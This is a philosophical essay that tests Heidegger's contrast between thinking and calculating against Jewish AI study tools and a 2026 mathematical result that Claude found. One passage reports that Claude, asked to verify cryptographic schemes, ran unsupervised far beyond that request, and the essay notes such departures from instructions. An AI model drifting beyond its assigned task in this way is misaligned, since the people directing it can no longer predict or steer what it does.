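The critics are defending the ideal of studying Torah *lishmah*, for its own sake. An essay in The Lehrhaus, an online journal of Jewish thought, discusses Rabbi Norman Lamm's view that Judaism values the process as much as the product and prefers struggling toward an answer to taking a shortcut. A writer in Jewish Vues calls advanced Torah learning a spiritual discipline and a form of service to God, and denies that Torah is "simply information to be processed." Atkins, by contrast, wants Yochai to serve people whatever "the purpose of their reading is." He could cite the Talmud's advice to study Torah even for the wrong reasons, because people who do so will come to study it for its own sake. But that works only if they keep studying, and people satisfied with a quick answer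 may stop.

Other critics are concerned about the study partner. Rocker (2026), in *Helping hand or bad tutor?*, describes a mock trial of ChatGPT at the London School of Jewish Studies, where the question was whether technology might undermine study in pairs. The article quotes a saying from *Ethics of the Fathers*, a collection of rabbinic maxims, that the Divine Presence rests between two people who sit and discuss Torah. If that is why people study in pairs, it matters a great deal whether a chatbot can be the second party. A view about machine thinking could have helped Atkins here, but he relies instead on his prediction that people will go on meeting each other.

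That prediction has some support from Moshe Koppel, whom the Lehrhaus essay describes as a proponent of AI. He has a similar hope that communal study could relieve the loneliness of a world that is fully online and perhaps without work. But DZ Kalman, who studies Judaism and technology at the Shalom Hartman Institute, would keep AI out of some things on principle. He told Jewish Insider that rabbis shouldn't use it to write sermons, because people in religious communities want at least one place where they are free of machines. Yochai's refusal to write a d'var Torah partly meets this objection, though Kalman might still object to the machine's presence.

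Yochai is more open to criticism on questions of Jewish law. When the Orthodox Union released an AI study app in March 2026, Rabbi Netanel Wiederblank, who teaches at Yeshiva University, said that AI should not resolve rabbinic debates. He noted that the Orthodox Union itself tells people not to rely on the app for practical rulings, and he wondered what it was for. Aish, a Jewish educational organization, offers an "AI rabbi" with a similar disclaimer. When a journalist asked it what Maimonides would have said about stem-cell research, it replied that he would probably permit the research if it saved lives, and referred the journalist to contemporary rabbis.

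Sefaria's chief product officer, Michael Kellman, said he recoiled from a bot that answered such questions in the persona of Maimonides. Mordechai Lightstone, a rabbi who works with Jews in the technology industry and advocates AI, similarly warns that people who ascribe emotions, consciousness or a soul to it risk turning a tool into an idol. Atkins named his chatbot after Shimon bar Yochai, a sage who spent twelve years in a cave studying Torah, which makes it a little easier for users to forget that they are talking to a machine. He was amused that the name contains the letters AI.

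Some of the opposition to AI has little to do with study. Byron (2026) reports in *The Jewish Case Against AI* that Haredi (strictly Orthodox) rabbis agree with the secular left that AI threatens the entire social fabric. Eliezer Simcha Weiss, who represents Israel's Chief Rabbinate to the Vatican, urged the Catholic Church to think of AI less as a Tower of Babel and more as the Golem of Prague. In the legend, a rabbi makes the golem out of clay to protect the Jews, and in many versions it runs out of control. In an older story from the Talmud, Rabbi Zeira recognizes an artificial man because the man cannot answer when spoken to, a test that chatbots would pass.

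Hollander (2026), in *Jews are having the wrong conversation about artificial intelligence*, complains that Jewish discussions of AI mostly address philosophical questions, such as what it means to be human, when Jews should be working out how to protect humanity. Heidegger's priorities in 1955 were almost the reverse, since he feared the loss of meditative thinking more than a world war. In his interviews, Atkins falls somewhere between the two. He talks about alignment and how chatbots affect their users, but most of his effort goes into education.

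### Whether the tools fit Heidegger

Heidegger would have objected to much about Yochai, which turns the Jewish tradition into something like standing-reserve, available whenever anyone asks. People have used it in six languages, and developers can build their own Torah applications with it. The title "A Vector Database" goes further, at least as a metaphor, by presenting Oral Torah itself as stored information. Atkins also wants to make study easier to begin and "delightful," while Heidegger complained in his Messkirch address that people take everything in as quickly and cheaply as they can and forget it just as quickly.

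Virgil would have puzzled Heidegger too. In his Freiburg lectures he called Socrates the purest thinker of the West, because Socrates spent his life exposed to the pull of what withdraws from thought. He said this was also why Socrates wrote nothing. By that standard, it is odd to call a program trained on an enormous amount of writing "Socratic", though the description is reasonable if it means only that Virgil asks questions.

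But Heidegger's own advice was releasement, which means using devices while staying free of them. Yochai's refusal to write a d'var Torah fits this advice. It also fits what Heidegger told his students about teaching, which he considered harder than learning because a teacher has to let the students learn. He said good teachers often leave the impression that one learns nothing from them, if learning means picking up useful information. A user who asks Yochai for a talk and gets a series of questions may have the same impression. But Heidegger also said that teachers have far more to learn than their students do, and it isn't clear what Yochai would learn from its users.

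Whether Yochai fits releasement depends on the user as well as the design, because releasement is an attitude people have. One user looks up a source before a class and then argues about it with a classmate. Another sends every question to the WhatsApp number without first thinking about it for a minute. Only the first is using the device in the way Heidegger recommended. Atkins can make this kind of use easier or harder, and Yochai does some of each, since its questions slow down a person who is preparing a talk while its instant rulings speed up a group chat. But someone who asks about socks wants a definite result, and was already calculating in Heidegger's sense when the only option was to phone a rabbi.

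Atkins departs from Heidegger more clearly in what he hopes for. Heidegger thought people could at most prepare for a new relation to Being, while Atkins expects a renewal of learning and is building software to support it. In his 2018 book, Atkins already wanted more practical advice than Heidegger gave. The software also suits his preference for a tradition over native soil, because people can access a tradition on their phones.

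The standard in Atkins's book is harder for Yochai to meet. He criticized the instrumental conception of truth there, and a user who needs a talk by Friday is likely to value Torah mainly for its usefulness. Atkins could reply that people have always brought such requests to rabbis, and that some of them stayed to study.

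## Does the contrast between thinking and calculating hold for present AI?

Atkins has not said whether a language model thinks, but several other readers of Heidegger have. They mostly had in mind chatbots that made up facts and repeated the obvious. A mathematical result from October 2026 is a harder test of their views, because people usually call such work thinking when a person does it.

### A machine refutes two hypotheses

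3SUM is the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list of whole numbers add up to zero. The textbook algorithm takes about n² steps for a list of n numbers, so doubling the length of the list quadruples the time. All-pairs shortest paths (APSP) is the problem of finding the length of the shortest route between every two points in a network, and the textbook methods take about n³ steps for n points. After failing for decades to lower these exponents even slightly, researchers came to assume that it was impossible. They used this assumption to explain why they couldn't find faster algorithms for many other problems either.

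The evidence for the two hypotheses was mostly that clever people had failed to disprove them. Bill Gasarch, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, admitted this in a draft from about 2024, which he published in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) after the hypotheses had been disproved. He believed both and wished there were a theorem to support his belief, but doubted that anyone could prove one.

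Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, refute both. Their algorithms take about n^1.9992 steps for 3SUM and n^2.9995 for APSP. For a list of a million numbers, n^1.9992 is only about 1 percent less than n², and they say the omitted constant factors are enormous, so the algorithms have no practical use yet. The result matters because it shows that the exponents can be lowered below 2 and 3.

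Anthropic's model Claude found the central algorithm while an Anthropic employee was using an internal research version of it to investigate open problems in cryptography. One of these concerned schemes that are secure only if a problem related to 3SUM is hard. Claude's task was to verify and improve the schemes, but it found a faster way to solve that problem, first for typical cases and then for all cases. The session ran to 16 million tokens (fragments of words) with no human input. Alman and Vassilevska Williams then simplified and extended the result, and an Anthropic model checked the main theorems in Lean, a program that verifies every step of a proof.

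Specialists already knew how to turn 3SUM into a question about triangles in a network, and that question into the multiplication of two long, thin tables of numbers. The product is a huge table, but 3SUM needs only some of its entries. Known methods either compute the whole table or work out the needed entries one by one, and neither is fast enough. Claude started from Don Coppersmith's 1982 method, which splits the multiplication into a branching tree of smaller ones, and skipped every branch that no needed entry uses. This saves enough work because Coppersmith's method uses a formula by Arnold Schönhage that makes many entries share the same branches. With most methods of this kind, skipping branches would save too little.

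The two authors had tried similar ideas with other formulas, without success. Vassilevska Williams later gave two public Claude models a student's old notes on the approach, along with Coppersmith's paper, and each model reached the result in about an hour. Without the notes, neither got past the first step in three attempts.

Claude produced a correct proof by combining known pieces of mathematics in a way that experts had looked for and missed. It did not invent a new kind of mathematics, but it reasoned mathematically by any ordinary standard, and did so well.

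### Why Heidegger could still call it calculation

Heidegger could accept all of this and still call it calculation. The problem and the permitted operations were the given conditions, and the result was definite because an algorithm either beats the old exponent or doesn't. But he would have had to call it calculation even if Alman and Vassilevska Williams had found the algorithm on their own, so the label, though correct, doesn't distinguish machines from people.

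Heidegger's example of the cabinetmaker makes even the label "calculating" less certain. A good apprentice responds to the wood, and picking out Schönhage's formula for a property that others had overlooked is a little like knowing which plank will take a joint. Heidegger would probably answer that the apprentice responds to wood as something that belongs in people's homes and lives, and that an exponent doesn't belong there.

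A meditative question about the same matter would differ from the questions researchers asked first, which are good and call for definite answers. Gasarch suggested a replacement hypothesis, that nobody can get the exponent for 3SUM below 1.5, and joked that it would hold until an AI system did. Alman and Vassilevska Williams also ask which hypotheses should replace the old ones.

The cryptographers whose schemes Claude was checking use hard problems to secure information, so even what nobody can do becomes a resource to keep in stock. No theorem would settle what this use of our own inability shows about us.

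Later in October, Anthropic posted *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), which refutes a third famous hypothesis about hard problems. A label on the page gives the extent of human understanding as "some parts." If a computer has verified a proof that no person fully understands, do we know what we wanted to learn from it?

A language model can also write questions like these, and may do it better than most people. Heidegger would distinguish producing a question from staying with it. Whether he is justified depends on how well his contrast between thinking and calculating holds up against four objections.

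### Machines without written rules

The computers of the 1950s followed instructions that a programmer had written. Developers of language models instead adjust billions of numbers until the model predicts text well, and nobody writes rules for what it should answer. Thomson points out that GPT learned to write computer code without being explicitly trained to, but adds that this is less mysterious than it sounds because its training data contained an immense amount of code.

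This difference damages an argument that the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus built on Heidegger in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). As Klun (2024) explains it in *Kaj pomeni misliti?* (Slovene for "What does it mean to think?"), people learn to handle things like plates and forks before they form any definitions of them. Dreyfus concluded that programmers could never spell out enough of this know-how to make a computer intelligent. That was a good argument against the AI of his day, but nobody has to spell out the know-how for a language model. He also thought that a computer would need a body to be intelligent, but the 3SUM result makes that hard to maintain about mathematics.

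Heidegger's own contrast still holds, because he defined calculation by its relation to a purpose already given, not by rules. Thomson similarly grants that AI systems may come up with surprising means or subgoals, but he sees no evidence that they set their own ends. He doubts that anything could move a system that cares about nothing to do so. Claude's detour fits this description fairly well, since attacking the assumption behind a scheme is one way to verify the scheme, but it was still far from what the employee had asked for. If systems keep departing this far from their instructions, it will become hard to tell a new subgoal from a new end.

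### People who do not think either

If we are still not thinking, as Heidegger told his students, then the contrast does not separate people from machines.

The obvious reply is that people at least can think. Thomson strengthens this reply by reading Heidegger's German for "still not" as suggesting "ever not yet", meaning that thinking is always arriving and never finished. On this reading, people who are not thinking are still open to it, which makes them different from something that was never open to thinking at all.

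But this reply works only if machines never received the letter, and Heidegger gave no argument that this is true of machines like these. Thomson and Klun both try to supply one. Thomson says ChatGPT is like a Dasein without the *Da*, meaning that it has no "here," no world of its own in which things matter. He says there is at present nothing it is like to be a language model, just as there is nothing it is like to be a chair. He sees a sign of this in the way chatbots make up facts when they should notice that they don't know.

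That sign has become less reliable, as Thomson half expected when he called such weaknesses partly correctable. In one of Vassilevska Williams's trials without the notes, the model wrote that it could not find a refutation and that there was probably none to find by that route. The second claim was false, but human experts have made the same mistake.

Klun holds that thinking is a way of existing, not an extra ability. People always think in some mood (he counts indifference as one), with a body, and with a future they know will end. When Vassilevska Williams first saw Claude's proof, she was angry with herself for having come so close. Klun could say that her anger was part of how she understood the proof. He also argues that computers have no access to what people experience as nothingness. A zero in a computer's memory is still something, while a person who loses someone they love feels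 an absence that no symbol captures.

Michael Millerman, who runs an online philosophy school, also starts from Heidegger but reaches a different conclusion. In Millerman School's *The First Self-Interpreting Technology*, he recalls Heidegger's view that only human beings interpret themselves and their world, while a cup or a hammer only appears in a world that someone else interprets. But AI can explain itself to you and sometimes explain you to yourself, so Millerman concludes that it is the first technology that interprets itself and that we therefore can't think of it as "just a tool."

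He also cites Anthropic's interpretability research as an attempt to understand how Claude interprets us and itself. This is weak support, because researchers can study a system's internals whether or not the system interprets anything.

A reader commenting under the essay identifies the real disagreement. For Heidegger, people interpret because their own existence is at stake for them, so the question is whether anything is at stake for the AI. The reader also suggests that a language model only recombines past acts of expression into a kind of average. This doesn't fit the 3SUM case, since the average opinion about 3SUM was that nobody could do it. The first point does fit. AI interprets if that means producing explanations, but Heidegger meant having something at stake, and Millerman has not shown that AI does.

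### A claim that nothing could refute

Even if a machine refuted every open hypothesis in mathematics and wrote moving essays about death, Thomson and Klun could still say that it had no world and did not exist in the human way. People have already discounted success on Turing's test in a similar way. According to The New York Review of Books, those who say that the new chatbots have passed it often conclude that the test must be unreliable, because the chatbots clearly lack humanlike intelligence. It is sometimes right to reject a test after seeing who passes, but someone who rejects every test that a machine passes is no longer testing anything.

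Klun anticipates a version of this objection from defenders of AI, who say that only actions and brain processes can be checked empirically. He answers with Kant, who held that observation cannot prove human freedom but that we must assume it, because morality makes no sense without it. Similarly, Klun says, people know their own thinking from the inside, and a science that works only from the outside cannot override that knowledge.

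This is a reasonable defense of human thinking, but it doesn't show that machines lack it. If we know thinking only from the inside, Klun can't say what a language model lacks, because he has no inside view of one. He argues that ChatGPT has nothing in mind because it only produces one word after another through a sequence of digital processes. But he rejects the same inference when someone describes a person as a sequence of processes in the brain. He could correctly reply that we also have an inside view of people, but our lack of one for ChatGPT doesn't show that it has no inner life.

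Turing observed in 1950 that we don't verify that other people think either, but follow a polite convention that everyone does. We have better grounds for extending this convention to a neighbor than to a chatbot, because the neighbor has the same kind of brain as we do and did not learn to talk by imitating billions of pages of text. These differences are reasons to doubt that machines think, but Klun and Thomson express something closer to certainty that they don't.

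### Thinking as what a system does

Turing avoided the difficulty by replacing the question "Can machines think?", which he called "too meaningless to deserve discussion", with his test. In *The Case That A.I. Is Thinking*, a New Yorker article, Somers (2025) defines thinking as using a "compressed model of the world" to predict what will happen. According to Cal Newport's *When it Comes to AI*, this definition comes partly from a 2003 book by Eric Baum. For example, a cook who knows that wet food spits in hot oil can predict that it will spit without remembering every pan. Somers finds that language models work in much the same way. He denies that ChatGPT has an inner life, but says it seems to know what it is talking about.

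Heidegger could reply that this defines calculation well, since predicting something means reckoning with what is given and counting on a result. The definition answers the first of his four questions, what the word "thinking" means, but not the last, what calls on us to think.

Somers and Thomson therefore disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Both deny that ChatGPT has an inner life, and both find it capable, though Thomson is less impressed. They differ mainly over whether to call it a thinker. Somers's usage is closer to ordinary English, since nobody would say that a colleague who had refuted the 3SUM hypothesis had done it without thinking.

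### The people who use the machines

The last two objections are the strongest against the claim that language models cannot think. Language models do think in the ordinary sense of the word, and nobody has shown that they can't think in Heidegger's special sense. The point about written rules refutes Dreyfus's argument more than Heidegger's, and the point about people who don't think is a problem only for someone who wanted to use the contrast to distinguish humans from machines.

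None of the four refutes Heidegger's claim that people might come to accept calculation as the only kind of thinking. Better machines could make this more likely, since people may come to measure themselves by what the machines do well. Klun thinks this danger is greater now than ever. Thomson reads the phrase "the age of artificial intelligence" as also meaning a time when a fake intelligence, good at finding means to ends, keeps people from seeing how little they understand their situation.

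Some of the people Somers interviewed illustrate the worry. In an extract in UCLA Faculty Association's *Just a Thought* (2025), the neuroscientist Doris Tsao says that machine learning has taught us more about the essence of intelligence than a century of neuroscience. She may be right about intelligence in Somers's sense. Klun would object only if she took this to be the whole of human thinking, which she doesn't say. In a passage in Delight Springs' *The case for AI thinking* (2025), another neuroscientist, Uri Hasson, fears that researchers might succeed in understanding how the brain works, and says that trying to may have been a colossal mistake. He compares AI researchers to the nuclear scientists of the 1930s.

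We can partly check the claim about people, unlike the claim about machines, by watching how people react. Heidegger did this in 1955 when he complained that nobody asked what the chemist's forecast would mean. Reactions to the 3SUM result offer a small comparison. Gasarch soon proposed new exponents. But about a week after the paper appeared, Vassilevska Williams asked who deserves credit when a machine draws on a whole field's ideas, and whether publications have any purpose beyond explanation. She concluded that readers can really see only whether a paper brings new understanding.
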